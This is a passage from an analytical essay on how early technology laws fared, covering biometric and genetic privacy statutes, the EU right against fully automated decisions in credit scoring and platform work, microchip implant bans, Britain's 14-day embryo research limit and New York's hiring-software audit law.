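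The critics have a stronger case when they argue that the damages are disproportionate. The act sets the same minimum award for a fingerprint that never left a time clock as for facial data that a company sold to strangers. A small employer may have bought a scanner without knowing that the law applied, and until 2024 the per-scan rule could have ruined it for that mistake. The amendment addressed the size of that risk, but workplace cases continue. Bilyk (2026), in *State contractor exemption doesn't shield UP from truckers' IL fingerprint scan suit*, reports that a class action by potentially thousands of drivers against Union Pacific can go ahead.

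### Texas waited for its attorney general

Texas's 2009 law covers much the same biometric data, but only the state attorney general can enforce it, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. Attorney General Ken Paxton filed the first suit in February 2022, against Meta over Facebook's Tag Suggestions. Illinois users had sued over the same feature seven years earlier, and the company had announced three months before Paxton's suit that it would shut the feature down.

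Meta settled with Texas for $1.4 billion in July 2024, more than twice what it paid in Illinois. Google agreed in May 2025 to pay Texas $1.375 billion over claims about face and voice data, location tracking and private browsing, so it is unclear how much of that sum is due to the biometric law. Both settlements went to the state rather than to the people whose faces and voices the companies had allegedly recorded.

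These settlements are weak evidence that the Texas law changed products, because a state can win a large settlement after a company has changed its product. Facebook had already shut down the feature, and Google said it had long since changed the policies at issue.

Yet the law seems to have had some influence before anyone enforced it. Google withheld its selfie feature from Texas in 2018, four years before the state's first suit. Google was already facing a BIPA suit over its photo service, so its lawyers were presumably alert to similar laws elsewhere. The threat of enforcement was enough to keep out a playful new feature, but it did not stop Facebook from running an established one, Tag Suggestions, in Texas for about a decade.

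Texas and Illinois are also not independent tests of public and private enforcement. Facebook had agreed to pay $650 million to avoid a trial in the Illinois litigation, which must have made the Texas case look more promising. Without those private suits, the Texas law might have gone unenforced even longer.

### The genetic act wakes up

Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act of 1998 went largely unused for longer than BIPA did. It forbids employers from requesting genetic information as a condition of employment and, like GINA, counts a family member's disease as genetic information. Damages range from $2,500 to $15,000. Bloomberg Government's *Illinois' Genetic Privacy Law Demands Careful Data Collection* notes that plaintiffs brought only a handful of cases before 2023, typically about home DNA kits.

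Faegre Drinker's *Employers Beware Sudden Spike in Class Actions* (2023) counts two class actions in 2021, none in 2022 and at least 20 in eight months of 2023. Eimer Stahl puts the total from 2023 to March 2025 at more than 100. Most of the suits were about medical examinations for new jobs that included questions about relatives' illnesses.

Lawyers had learned from BIPA that they could sue without showing harm, and the genetic act offered larger sums. An employer that asked 100 applicants about their parents' health could owe between $250,000 and $1.5 million. No new genetic technology explains the timing of the suits. The 2024 limit on BIPA damages, which Eimer Stahl also mentions as a reason for the shift, may have kept the suits coming but can't have started them, because they began a year earlier.

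If the allegations in these suits are true, many employers were still asking these questions 25 years after the state banned them. Eimer Stahl suggests that some don't realize their old procedures are still in use. Some employers were therefore probably violating the act even in the years when few people sued under it.

Courts disagree about how far Illinois's Genetic Information Privacy Act extends. Bloomberg Tax's *Avoid Illinois Genetic Privacy Lawsuits With Training, Consent* (2026), by lawyers who defend companies, reports that some judges think any question about an applicant's family medical history violates the act, while others think the history must include an illness that suggests the applicant has a genetic risk. Federal judges also disagree about whether someone can sue in federal court without an injury beyond the violation itself. Inside Privacy's *Employers Beware New Wave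 of Illinois Genetic Information Privacy Act Litigation* reports that a state court dismissed a case in which a hospital had asked a worker about her own medical condition rather than her family's. In December 2025 a state appeals court held that the act's limits on insurers don't apply to life insurance, which GINA doesn't cover either.

The defense lawyers advise employers to review their medical questions and train examiners to assess only the abilities a job requires. If employers follow that advice, the act will have changed their behavior about 25 years late, and more because they fear lawsuits than because they respect the original ban.

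Law360's *Parties Clash Over Scope Of GIPA In DNA Test-Taker's Suit* describes a continuing dispute over home DNA tests, in which a company accused of sharing customers' information with Google argues that the act protects test results, not the fact that someone took a test. The legislature has meanwhile extended the act to biomarkers, such as the proteins in blood that can indicate Alzheimer's disease, starting in January 2027, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement's *Illinois Passes Privacy Protection for Alzheimer's*. Blood tests for these proteins were not available to patients in 1998, and a genetic definition might not have covered them.

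## Legal history since 1978: the right against fully automated decisions

Illinois's genetic privacy act went largely unused for about 25 years before lawyers revived it. Europe's right against fully automated decisions went largely unused for even longer. France enacted it in 1978, and the EU included versions of it in a 1995 directive and in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), did not have a chance to interpret the GDPR version until December 2023, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). By then software was ranking job applicants, suspending drivers and scoring borrowers.

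### What computers decided in 1978

The French law that the Sénat adopted in December 1977 is better known for its rule on automated profiles, but another article let people find out and dispute the data and reasoning behind an automated result that an organization used against them.

Computers at the time mostly carried out rules that officials had written. They calculated benefits, matched names across files and picked out records that met fixed criteria, much as the health ministry's GAMIN system did with newborns. The Oslo legal scholar Lee Bygrave explains in *Machine Learning, Cognitive Sovereignty and Data Protection Rights* that such software follows "if-then" rules and can hardly adapt. Lawyers were already preparing for more such software, and in 1974 a German journal had published an article on drafting laws so that computers could apply them.

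A Sénat paper on the French bill warned that officials might form a stereotyped and false picture of someone from scattered data. It also said the government's main aim was less to protect freedoms than to give automated processing an official place. At least some senators didn't expect the law to restrict computing much.

### Three versions of the same right

*Minding the machine* (Bygrave, 2000) lists Portugal and Spain among the very few countries that copied the French rule before the EU did. In 1990, the European Commission argued for a Europe-wide version because it feared that people would lose any influence over institutions that judged them only by their "data shadow". Two years later it added that officials might trust a computer's result too much because it looked objective.

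| Law | Decisions it covers | The computer's part in the decision | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, 1978 | Judgments of human behavior by public or private bodies, with a stricter rule for courts | An automated profile is the "seul fondement" (sole basis) | None in the article itself |
| EU directive, Article 15, 1995 | Those with legal effects, or that "significantly" affect a person | "based solely on automated processing of data intended to evaluate certain personal aspects" | Contracts, and laws that include safeguards |
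| GDPR, Article 22, since 2018 | Those with legal effects, or that "similarly significantly" affect a person | "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" | Necessity for a contract, laws that include safeguards, and explicit consent |

Every revision kept the idea of a "sole" basis. The EU dropped the stricter rule for courts, but France kept it. *Amendement N° CL104* (Forteza, 2018) repeated the ban on basing a court's judgment of someone's behavior on an automated assessment of personality.

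The 1995 directive also turned a flat prohibition into a right that people might have to exercise. Belgium implemented it as a prohibition anyway, while Norway left it to individuals to object. The GDPR still words it as a right, but the CJEU has since read it as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains.

The GDPR also seems to cover more kinds of decision. Bygrave now thinks Article 22 applies to an automated decision even if it involves no personal profile. He had argued the opposite in *The Right Not to Be Subject to Automated Decisions Based on Profiling* (Mendoza and Bygrave, 2017).

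The drafters had foreseen credit scoring, the use that finally brought the right to the CJEU. In 1992 the Commission discussed lenders that scored loan applicants by computer. It thought a lender could approve a loan automatically but should protect an applicant who scored badly, for instance by delaying its answer until someone had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. The final directive named creditworthiness as one of its examples. A failure to foresee the technology therefore doesn't explain why the right went unused.

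### A house of cards

Bygrave compared Article 15 to a house of cards because it applied only if four conditions all held, so an organization could avoid it by ensuring that any one did not hold. There had to be a decision, the decision had to affect the person legally or significantly, it had to rest solely on automated processing, and the processing had to evaluate something about the person's character.

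The right didn't cover several everyday cases. A cash machine that refuses to pay out because the account is empty isn't evaluating anyone's character, unlike software that refuses credit after analyzing years of payments. The Commission thought that mailing a brochure to people selected by computer didn't affect them enough for the right to apply. Bygrave was less sure about online marketing, because a website might use a profile to charge some visitors more than others.

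The exceptions removed many of the remaining cases. Under the 1995 directive, a company could fully automate a decision about a contract if it gave the customer what she had asked for. Bygrave objected that a customer can be harmed even when she gets what she asked for. A bank's software might approve her loan but ignore facts that would have earned her a larger one on better terms. She may never notice, and the right wouldn't help her if she did. Even a successful objection could only make the organization reconsider its criteria, not change them.

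Researchers from FIDIS, a European project on identity and privacy, looked for court cases on Article 15 and found none. German courts did hear disputes about credit scores, but the applicants gained little. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice let SCHUFA, the country's main credit agency, keep its scoring formula secret from a woman whom a lender had refused car finance.

The lack of cases is hard to interpret, as it was for the US ban on genetic discrimination. Bygrave wrote in 2000 that fully automated decisions of the kind in Article 15 still seemed far from widespread, so there may have been little to challenge. He defended the article as a signal to companies about roughly where the limits lay. But even the EU's 2000 agreement with the United States on data transfers left out the article's principle.

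### The clerk who always agrees

The word "solely" let organizations avoid the right easily by having an employee confirm whatever the computer recommended. Cloisters, a London barristers' chambers, writes in *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word had long caused concern.

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing 960 loan applications a day, and two clerks must confirm every refusal. If each clerk works eight hours, they have one minute per application. If they never overrule the software, it effectively decides every case.

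In 2000, Bygrave argued that a decision is still solely automated if a person formally takes it but nobody actively assesses the computer's result. The EU's data protection regulators took much the same position in the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which require a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the outcome.

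The harder problem was proof, because a rejected applicant can't see how long the clerk spent on the file. A bank could add a clerk, leave its software unchanged and claim that the rule didn't apply. That is close to complying only on paper, although a clerk costs more than a new consent form and may sometimes catch a mistake.

### Drivers and couriers

Workers for app-based companies took this point to court before the CJEU ruled on it. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts over suspected fraud, and the drivers argued in Amsterdam that software had made the decisions. In March 2021 the district court accepted Uber's claim that a team of employees had made them. But in April 2023 the court of appeal held that Uber hadn't shown that its employees' role was much more than symbolic, so Article 22 applied and the drivers were entitled to an explanation.

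Both courts applied the same text. The drivers won on appeal because the judges examined more closely what the employees had done and expected Uber to prove it. Six months later, a Dutch court found that Uber still hadn't given a proper explanation and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties. The district court had also ruled in 2021 that Ola, a competing taxi app, made an automated decision when its software deducted money from drivers' earnings.

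In 2021 Italy's data protection authority fined Foodinho, which runs the delivery app Glovo there, €2.6 million. Foodinho's software scored its couriers and let those with high scores choose their shifts first. The authority ordered the company to check its algorithms for errors and discrimination and to give couriers a way to contest decisions.

It fined Foodinho again in November 2024, for €5 million. That investigation began after the company sent a standard deactivation message to the account of a courier who had died in a road accident. A second fine three years after the first suggests that Foodinho hadn't changed enough, though the two investigations didn't cover exactly the same conduct.

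Deliveroo did drop a similar shift-booking system in Italy in late 2020, before the authority fined it too. But a trade union was suing the company over the system at the time under discrimination law, and won. That suit is at least as likely as Article 22 to explain the change.

### When a score became a decision

The case that reached the CJEU concerned credit scoring, a much older technology. A lender in Germany had refused someone credit because of a SCHUFA score, according to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. The applicant asked SCHUFA to explain the logic behind the score and to erase some of the data. SCHUFA gave the score and a general description of its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

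SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the probability that a person would repay, and that the lender made the decision. But if only the lender made a decision, the agency had no duty to explain its score, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen. The person could therefore be left without an explanation.

The CJEU closed the gap in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, as quoted in the National Law Review's summary. The German court that referred the case had found that banks almost always refused consumer loans to applicants with low scores. Because the score largely determined whether banks would lend, the agency had to comply with Article 22.

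A hypothetical loan application shows the difference. A bank refuses consumer loans to anyone whose credit score is below 600. An applicant with a score of 580 applies for €8,000, and a clerk confirms the refusal without looking at anything else.

| Question | Before the SCHUFA judgment | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the automated decision? | Arguably nobody, since the agency supplied a number and a clerk refused the loan | The agency, when it calculated the score |
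| Does the clerk's involvement matter? | Yes, unless the applicant can show that it was only a formality | Not to the agency's duties, because the score came first |
| What must the agency be able to show? | That it followed the general rules on personal data | Also that the applicant explicitly consented, that a law authorizes the scoring, or that a contract makes it necessary |
| What can the applicant find out? | Her data, her score and an outline of the method | How the agency used her data to reach the score |

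The result changes if the bank weighs the score against income and existing debts, and often lends to people below 600. The bank then doesn't draw strongly on the score, so the agency's calculation may fall outside Article 22. Banks can still keep their agencies outside the rule, but only by giving the score less influence, which changes how they decide. Outsiders will find it hard to check whether they have done so.

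The judgment puts the duty to comply on the credit agency, as Boardman and Lölfing note in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*. The same reasoning could apply well beyond credit. On the day of the judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner pointed out that AI systems often prepare decisions for people as credit agencies do, according to DataGuidance's *Hamburg*. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants might therefore be making automated decisions itself if employers rarely look past the top of the list.

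### What an explanation has to contain

In the next case, an Austrian phone operator refused to sign or extend a €10-a-month contract because the customer had failed an automated credit check by the agency Dun & Bradstreet. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) recounts that the customer was baffled because her credit score was good.

In *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025), the CJEU ruled that CK could require the agency to explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data in a form she could understand, according to datenschutz-notizen. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable a person to challenge the decision.

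Neither a complicated formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this standard. The court suggested that an agency might instead say how much the result would have changed with different data. The loan applicant with a score of 580 might learn that she would have scored 630 without two late payments. That would tell her what to dispute, and the agency wouldn't have to publish its formula.

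An agency can still claim that part of the explanation is a trade secret. But it must then give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs both sides' interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). In the 2014 German case, the agency's claim to secrecy had prevailed.

In 1978 France gave people a right to the reasoning behind automated results. Bygrave recognized in 2000 that such a right could affect how systems are designed, because an organization has to understand and record a system's logic in order to explain it. That was fairly easy with fixed rules. It is much harder with machine learning, in which software works out its own rules from examples, and Bygrave doubts that the GDPR's drafters fully appreciated the difficulty facing a company that must explain a system it struggles to understand.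 If courts insist on real explanations, lenders will have a reason to prefer simpler models.

### Signs of change in credit scoring

The law firm Noerr wrote after the SCHUFA judgment that credit agencies' business models were under great strain. This was a prediction by lawyers whose clients might need advice, and it doesn't show that anyone had changed a system.

Better evidence comes from SCHUFA itself, which has since announced a new score based on twelve criteria that consumers can look up and use to calculate their own result. This would change the product and not only the paperwork, as one would expect from a duty to explain. But SCHUFA was already trying to shed its reputation for secrecy before the judgment, so the court may only have strengthened a plan the company had other reasons to adopt.

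Some of the judgment's effect may come through newer, narrower laws. An EU directive on consumer credit, adopted two months before the SCHUFA judgment and due to apply from November 2026, lets borrowers demand an explanation and a human review when a lender assesses them automatically. A directive on platform work, adopted in 2024, requires a person to decide whether to suspend or close a worker's account, and gave member states until December 2026 to comply. Each directive names the use it covers, so companies have less room to argue about whether it applies. If lenders and delivery companies change their systems now, researchers will struggle to separate the directives' influence from Article 22's.

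### Britain loosens the rule

Legislators began to relax the right just after it became useful. Britain kept a copy of Article 22 after leaving the EU, but replaced it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. An organization generally no longer needs to meet one of the old rule's narrow exceptions to make a significant decision solely by computer, unless it uses sensitive data such as health records. The organization must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and obtain human intervention.

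A British bank can therefore automatically refuse someone like the €8,000 applicant and wait to see whether she complains. Many people won't complain, because they don't know they can or because they apply to another bank instead. Supporters of the change can argue that a quick automated decision with a proper appeal may serve applicants better than a decision by a clerk who has one minute for each file.

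The act also weakens the defense that a clerk took part in the decision, because it treats a decision as solely automated if no human was meaningfully involved. Parliament thus enacted roughly what Bygrave had argued 25 years earlier, but it also made it matter less whether a decision is automated.

### The EU's unfinished amendment

The Commission proposed its own changes on 19 November 2025 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law, as the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal* records. The proposal would have replaced the right in Article 22 not to be subject to decisions made by computer alone with a list of situations in which organizations may make such decisions.

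The Commission's wording would also have settled an argument about the exception for contracts. A company may use a fully automated decision if this is "necessary" for a contract. On a strict reading it never is, because the company could always hire people to decide. Under the Commission's wording, the exception would apply even if a person could have made the same decision. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, warned that automated decisions could become the default in employment and credit, with human intervention reduced to a formality.

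National governments resisted the new structure. The first draft from the Council, where they negotiate, removed it, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The second draft keeps Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to a note from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026). The more relaxed reading of "necessary" remains in a recital, an explanatory paragraph that guides courts but doesn't bind them as an article does. The practical result for a bank might be much the same, since judges often rely on recitals when a word is unclear.

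The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the Council's agreed position on the Digital Omnibus on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can start once Parliament has settled its own position, as White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. *Ranking*, by the privacy group noyb, counted more than 1,000 proposed amendments on privacy, so that may take some time. The European Parliament's *Plenary round-up* (2026) lists votes on two other simplification packages in late November, but not on this one. The present Article 22 therefore remains in force. The EU dealt with changes to its AI Act separately and completed them in the summer of 2026.

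The package could also weaken the right indirectly. Uber drivers built their cases partly on requests for their own data, and the Commission wants to let companies refuse requests they consider abusive. Muna Turki reports in *Digitaler Omnibus* that a European Trade Union Institute study, published in fall 2026, found that the proposal would weaken workers' data rights.

### Text for judges, little guidance for engineers

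There is hardly any evidence that in its first forty years the right influenced how anyone built a decision system. Engineers had no reason to design around a rule that no court had applied and that a clerk's signature seemed to satisfy. If the right changed anything, it was probably staffing, since some organizations may have kept a person at the end of an automated process so that the rule would not apply. Even that is uncertain, because they may also have kept someone there because they distrusted the software or needed a person to handle complaints.

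The right wasn't redundant, though. The GDPR ties the duty to explain a decision's logic to decisions that fall under Article 22. Without that article, the applicant in the SCHUFA case could still have asked for a copy of the data, but would have had a much weaker claim to know how the agency turned it into a score. The judges could also apply an idea from 1978 to a modern credit agency without new legislation, because the text described a kind of decision rather than a machine.

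The early wording influenced later laws more than it influenced computers. French legislators chose "sole basis" when automated profiles were rare. The EU repeated the phrase in 1995, and again in the GDPR, long after Bygrave had described how easily organizations could get around it. Courts then had to fix its weaknesses case by case. A legislature starting from scratch in 2016 might have asked how much the software influenced the outcome, which is roughly what the CJEU asked in 2023.

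## Legislative histories: an early law repealed, one never needed and one obeyed decades later

It took decades for a court to give much force to Europe's right against automated decisions. Other early laws have had different histories. Oregon repealed the central clause of its genetic privacy act after six years. Fourteen US states have outlawed forced microchip implants, although no American employer is on record as forcing one on a worker. Britain's limit on how long scientists can grow human embryos had no practical effect for 26 years. Scientists then came within a day or two of the limit and ended their experiments.

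### Oregon makes genes property

Oregon's act began in 1994, when a county medical society held meetings on medical privacy. A working group then drafted a bill on genetic tests. State of Oregon records that the bill represented a consensus of the major interest groups and changed only in its treatment of insurance. Nobody considered the bill's effects on medical research.

The drafters took the property clause from a national model law that the health lawyer George Annas and his colleagues at Boston University had proposed. Some supporters of the model law hoped it would settle a question raised by a California case, *Moore v. Regents of the University of California*. John Moore, a leukemia patient, had discovered that his doctor used cells from his removed spleen to create a cell line potentially worth billions of dollars. The state's Supreme Court rejected his ownership claim, fearing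 that allowing it would discourage research.

According to *The social life of genes* (Everett, 2003), the Oregon drafters meant the clause to supply a remedy that the rest of the act lacked. If a laboratory kept someone's genetic information without permission, she could sue it for damages for stealing her property. Her relatives could inherit the information, which might reveal their own risk of disease. The drafters also thought that judges and the public would easily understand ownership.

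### What researchers and drug companies objected to

SmithKline Beecham tried to get the clause repealed in 1997 and failed, but the legislature exempted anonymous research from the act. Two years later the drug industry's trade group, PhRMA, tried again together with Oregon Health Sciences University (OHSU), which did most of the state's biotechnology research. The Senate voted to drop the clause and the House refused. The legislature then asked a committee of officials, doctors, industry representatives and patients to study the problem.

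SmithKline Beecham's representative told the committee that the company had decided not to fund research in Oregon until the state settled the property question. OHSU said the clause had kept it from joining certain national studies. PhRMA's lobbyist also argued that the clause was bad for privacy, because people who own their genetic information can sell it and lose control over it.

Several committee members doubted that the clause had held back the industry. The lawsuits that companies feared had not appeared. In January 2001 a state senator asked whether anyone had filed a case over property in genetic material, and committee member Ted Falk replied that he knew of none in Oregon, according to the minutes of the Oregon Senate Committee on Judiciary (2001).

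Annas suspected that companies mainly disliked having to ask people for permission. A brief by the Oregon Legislature lends this some support, reporting that the act's consent requirement caused problems for medical researchers and the police. If consent was the main obstacle, repealing the property clause would not have helped researchers much.

Margaret Everett, the anthropologist who wrote the account of the drafters' aims, sat on the committee. Her son had died of a rare genetic disorder, and she joined expecting to defend the clause. She changed her mind partly because paying people for their DNA might pressure them into consenting. It was also unclear who should own a mutation that several relatives share.

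### Privacy and penalties replace property

The committee unanimously recommended replacing the property right with a right to privacy, and the legislature agreed in 2001. The new law set minimum damages of up to $250,000 for disclosing genetic information for commercial advantage. It also required an ethics board to review all proposed anonymous research and let patients keep their samples out of such research.

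PhRMA's lobbyist supported the bill and praised its stiff penalties. A company can avoid penalties by following the rules, but it could not predict how a court would rule on a research subject's claim to own a discovery. The property clause may therefore have helped Oregonians obtain a stronger law, since the industry had a reason to accept new penalties in exchange for the clause's removal.

The repeal is also a good example of the easy correction that Collingridge recommended. Oregon's mistake, if it was one, was in an ordinary statute that the legislature could change. Oregon was the first state with a comprehensive genetic privacy law, and its officials later wrote that they had expected to revise it as the technology developed. The correction still took three attempts over four years.

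### Did research in Oregon change?

Nobody seems to have measured whether the clause reduced research in Oregon. SmithKline Beecham was still campaigning for repeal, but if its statement was accurate, the clause constrained at least one company, although the drafters did not want companies to withhold research money.

OHSU's plans suggest the opposite. In October 2000, with the clause still in force, the university announced that it would try to raise $500 million for biotechnology research and hire 300 scientists. But the committee was about to recommend repeal, so the university may have expected the clause to be gone before it spent the money.

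Oregon set up a permanent committee, the Advisory Committee on Genetic Privacy and Research, to study the effects of its genetic privacy law, but gave it no money for the work. The committee's *2011 Report to the Oregon Legislature* (2011) says that it joined a grant proposal for a study of genetic privacy laws, and that the proposal failed twice. Student volunteers surveyed four hospitals and two large clinics, which told them that complying with a later rule on notifying patients had been expensive. The committee had doubts about the survey's methods, and the survey did not cover the property clause.

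A better study would compare the number of genetic research projects at OHSU and at a similar university in another state before 1995, while the clause was in force, and after 2001. A fall in Oregon alone, followed by a recovery, would support the companies' account. Researchers would still struggle to separate the effect of the property clause from that of the consent rules, which the legislature changed in the same years. Several other states kept property clauses, which might help with the comparison.

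### A ban on forced microchips

In 2006, Wisconsin legislators restricted the implanting of identification microchips in people, a practice that hardly existed. The chip is about the size of a grain of rice and sits under the skin, where a nearby scanner can read its number by radio. The Food and Drug Administration had approved one for medical use in 2004.

The Wisconsin Legislature's *2005 Wisconsin Act 482* (2006) forbids requiring anyone to have a microchip implanted. The state Senate approved the bill by 32 votes to 1. Its sponsor, Marlin Schneider, said in RFID Journal's *Wisconsin Bill to Ban Coerced Chip Implants* (2006) that employers should not be able to track workers "every time they walk into a bathroom". But he acknowledged knowing of no forced implant, according to Computerwoche's *Wisconsin law bars forced RFID implants*.

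North Dakota and California followed in 2007. *Washington state wants to keep employers from microchipping workers* (Gioino, 2026) lists 13 states with such laws, and Washington became the fourteenth when its governor signed a bill in March 2026. LexisNexis' *Washington Joins States Limiting Employer-Mandated Worker Microchipping* (2026) gives the number before Washington as "at least 11", perhaps because it uses a narrower definition.

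The laws differ in strictness. California's allows a civil penalty of up to $10,000, plus up to $1,000 for each day the violation continues, and lets the person with the implant sue. Alabama made a violation a felony. Nevada also prohibits programs in which people volunteer for implants. Washington forbids employers even to request that a worker get an implant, and lets workers sue for damages.

### Did employers ever want to do it?

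A few employers have tried implants, but apparently only with workers who agreed. In 2006 CityWatcher.com, a video surveillance company in Cincinnati, asked two employees who worked in its secure data center to have chips put in their forearms, and both did. In *Outlawing Employer Requirements that Workers Get RFID Chip Implants*, Ramasastry (2007) calls this the first such case in an American workplace. Ohio is not among the fourteen states with a law.

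The best-known program took place in Wisconsin in 2017, eleven years after the state passed its ban. The technology company Three Square Market offered its workers implants that could open doors, log them in to computers and pay for snacks. The program was legal because it was voluntary, and about 50 workers accepted, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Legislator To Introduce Bill Prohibiting Employers From Microchipping Workers* (2023).

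Three Square Market might well have made its program voluntary even without the Wisconsin law that barred companies from making implants compulsory. Employers in other countries also left the choice to their workers. Rodriguez (2019), in *Chipping in at Work*, describes a Belgian company, NewFusion, that offered a ring with a chip in it to employees who did not want an implant. At Epicenter, a center for start-ups in Sweden, about 150 people, or 7.5 percent of the workforce, had accepted implants.

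The states that never passed a ban provide a better test. Carnegie Council's *The Rise of Preemptive Bans on Human Microchip Implants* (2024) found no record of any US employer forcing a worker to have an implant, though thirty-seven states had no ban at the time. If many employers had wanted compulsory implants and only the law had stopped them, at least one would probably have tried it in those states during the previous eighteen years.

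The simplest explanation for why employers did not require implants is that they did not need them, because a plastic card opens the same doors and does not have to be surgically removed when a worker leaves. A large national employer might have avoided compulsory implants everywhere because they were illegal in California, which would hide the laws' effect, much as a nationwide redesign of a headset would. But a small company with one office in Ohio had no reason to worry about California law.

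There is no sign that anyone has enforced one of these laws either, probably because employers have not demanded implants. A worker whose employer did demand one would still have a clear rule to cite. Privacy scholars who praised Washington's bill valued it as a precaution, and a ban on something nobody does barely restricts employers. Joel McEntire, a Washington legislator, nevertheless objected that the bill went too far by restricting what managers could say about implants at work.

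The laws' more serious weakness is that employers can track workers without implants. In 2017 Amazon patented a wristband that could nudge warehouse workers to move their hands in a particular direction. Washington's law does not cover it, because the device sits above the skin. Ramasastry had pointed out the same problem with California's law ten years earlier, since a chip a worker swallowed might not count as an implant under the skin. Schneider wanted to stop employers from following people around, but his law covered only implants, and employers chose other methods. Rodriguez cites a 2007 survey in which 66 percent of employers already monitored internet connections.

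### A number chosen before anyone could reach it

Britain's 14-day limit on embryo research restricts scientists rather than granting an individual right. A committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the limit in 1984, and Parliament adopted it in 1990. An experiment must end after 14 days or when the primitive streak appears, whichever comes first, according to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025). Bristows' *Human embryo research* describes going past 14 days as "a purely imaginary notion" for the drafters.

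The teams in Cambridge and New York that nearly reached the limit in 2016 chose to end their experiments. The embryos might not have survived much longer, but the decision to stop is much stronger evidence of a law's influence than anything in the history of the microchip bans.

### Why scientists obeyed it

One reason is that the limit is a number. According to BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (2026), Warnock admitted that the choice of day was somewhat arbitrary but thought a clear limit was necessary because "everyone can count up to 14". She added that everyone can keep and examine records. A scientist planning an experiment knows exactly when it has to end, and an inspector can check the dates afterward. Scientists can't plan an experiment as confidently around a phrase such as "mental integrity".

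The state can also easily find the people the limit applies to, because British laboratories need a license before they begin research on human embryos. A laboratory that broke the rule could lose its license, and the researcher could go to prison. A scientist would take these risks for one more day of growth, which may yield only a single paper that no respectable journal would want to publish.

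Researchers could not easily avoid the limit by moving abroad, because many other countries adopted it too. BBC Science Focus lists the United States, Japan, China and the Netherlands among those where the rule governs research. In some places it is a professional guideline rather than a statute. The British Act did not apply to the New York team, but they stopped at about the same point, so British law cannot be the whole explanation. Scientists' own standards might have been enough in Cambridge too, although Warnock's committee and the law that followed did much to shape those standards.

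In May 2021 the International Society for Stem Cell Research relaxed its own 14-day guideline, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *International guidance limiting human embryo research to 14 days has been relaxed* (2021). British scientists still had to stop at 14 days because the Act had not changed. If laboratories in countries without a statute now go past 14 days and British ones do not, the difference will be a fairly good measure of what the law adds to the professional norm.

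The 14-day limit has also influenced experiments on embryo-like models built from stem cells, which the Act may not cover. In 2023 researchers in Israel grew such models for 14 days, and a British team then did the same. The biologist Robin Lovell-Badge told BBC Science Focus that the researchers could have continued but stopped because they were entering uncertain legal, ethical and scientific territory.

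Some scientists apparently stay well short of the limit. The Progress Educational Trust, a charity that supports extending it, says the limit discourages projects that even approach 14 days. The charity has an interest in stressing this drawback, but its claim is plausible because researchers may not want to spend years on a technique if the law will make them stop just as the work produces results.

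### What a limit can do that a right cannot

The embryo limit is strong evidence that an early law can be binding, but much weaker evidence that an early right can be. The limit applies even if nobody complains, and nobody can waive it, whereas a right over brain recordings usually depends on someone complaining, and headset users can sign much of it away.

A limit on headset companies, even a precise one, would also be harder to enforce than a limit on embryo research. Embryo research takes place in a small number of licensed laboratories, which need donated embryos and usually public approval to continue. A headset company can sell its product online to anyone and move the recordings to a server in another country.

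Some of the limit's features could still be applied to brain data. A legislature could require headset companies to delete raw brain recordings within 14 days. Engineers would know what to build, and an inspector could check whether recordings were still on a company's servers. A customer would not have to prove that the company had harmed her. Such a rule would protect her better than a general right to mental privacy that she has to enforce herself, though it might also destroy recordings that she or a medical researcher wanted to keep.

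### Pressure to extend the limit

Precision is a drawback when the number turns out to be wrong. Warnock's committee could not weigh the benefits of experiments that nobody knew how to do. According to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, many scientists now think that studying embryos after day 14 would help explain miscarriage and congenital disorders. The limit prevents them from testing this on intact human embryos.

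The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority, which licenses British embryo research, recommended in 2024 that Parliament extend the limit to 28 days. BioNews' *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the authority's chief executive announced the proposal at a conference marking forty years since the Warnock report. A regulator is well placed to judge whether scientists can comply with a new limit, but it cannot change an Act of Parliament.

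By mid-2026 Parliament had not done so. The Nuffield Council was reviewing the science, ethics and public attitudes, and planned to publish the results of a public dialogue that summer, followed by a final report. In *Science, ethics and the 14-day rule for human embryo research* (Devaney, 2025), the chair of the review's working group credits the limit with allowing valuable research and holding up for more than three decades. That record may be the best argument for replacing it with another fixed number of days. A 28-day limit would give scientists two more weeks, and inspectors could still check compliance by counting days.

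## Compliance checks and amendments: early laws on AI

New York City's Local Law 144 looked almost as easy to check as Britain's embryo limit. Employers that use certain hiring software must post online the results of a bias audit, which tests whether the software favors some groups of applicants over others. Researchers found very few posted audit results, and they couldn't tell whether the other employers were breaking the law or had nothing to post.

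### New York's missing audits

The city council passed the law in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. The law covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates for a job or promotion. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer can't use such a tool unless an auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify candidates.

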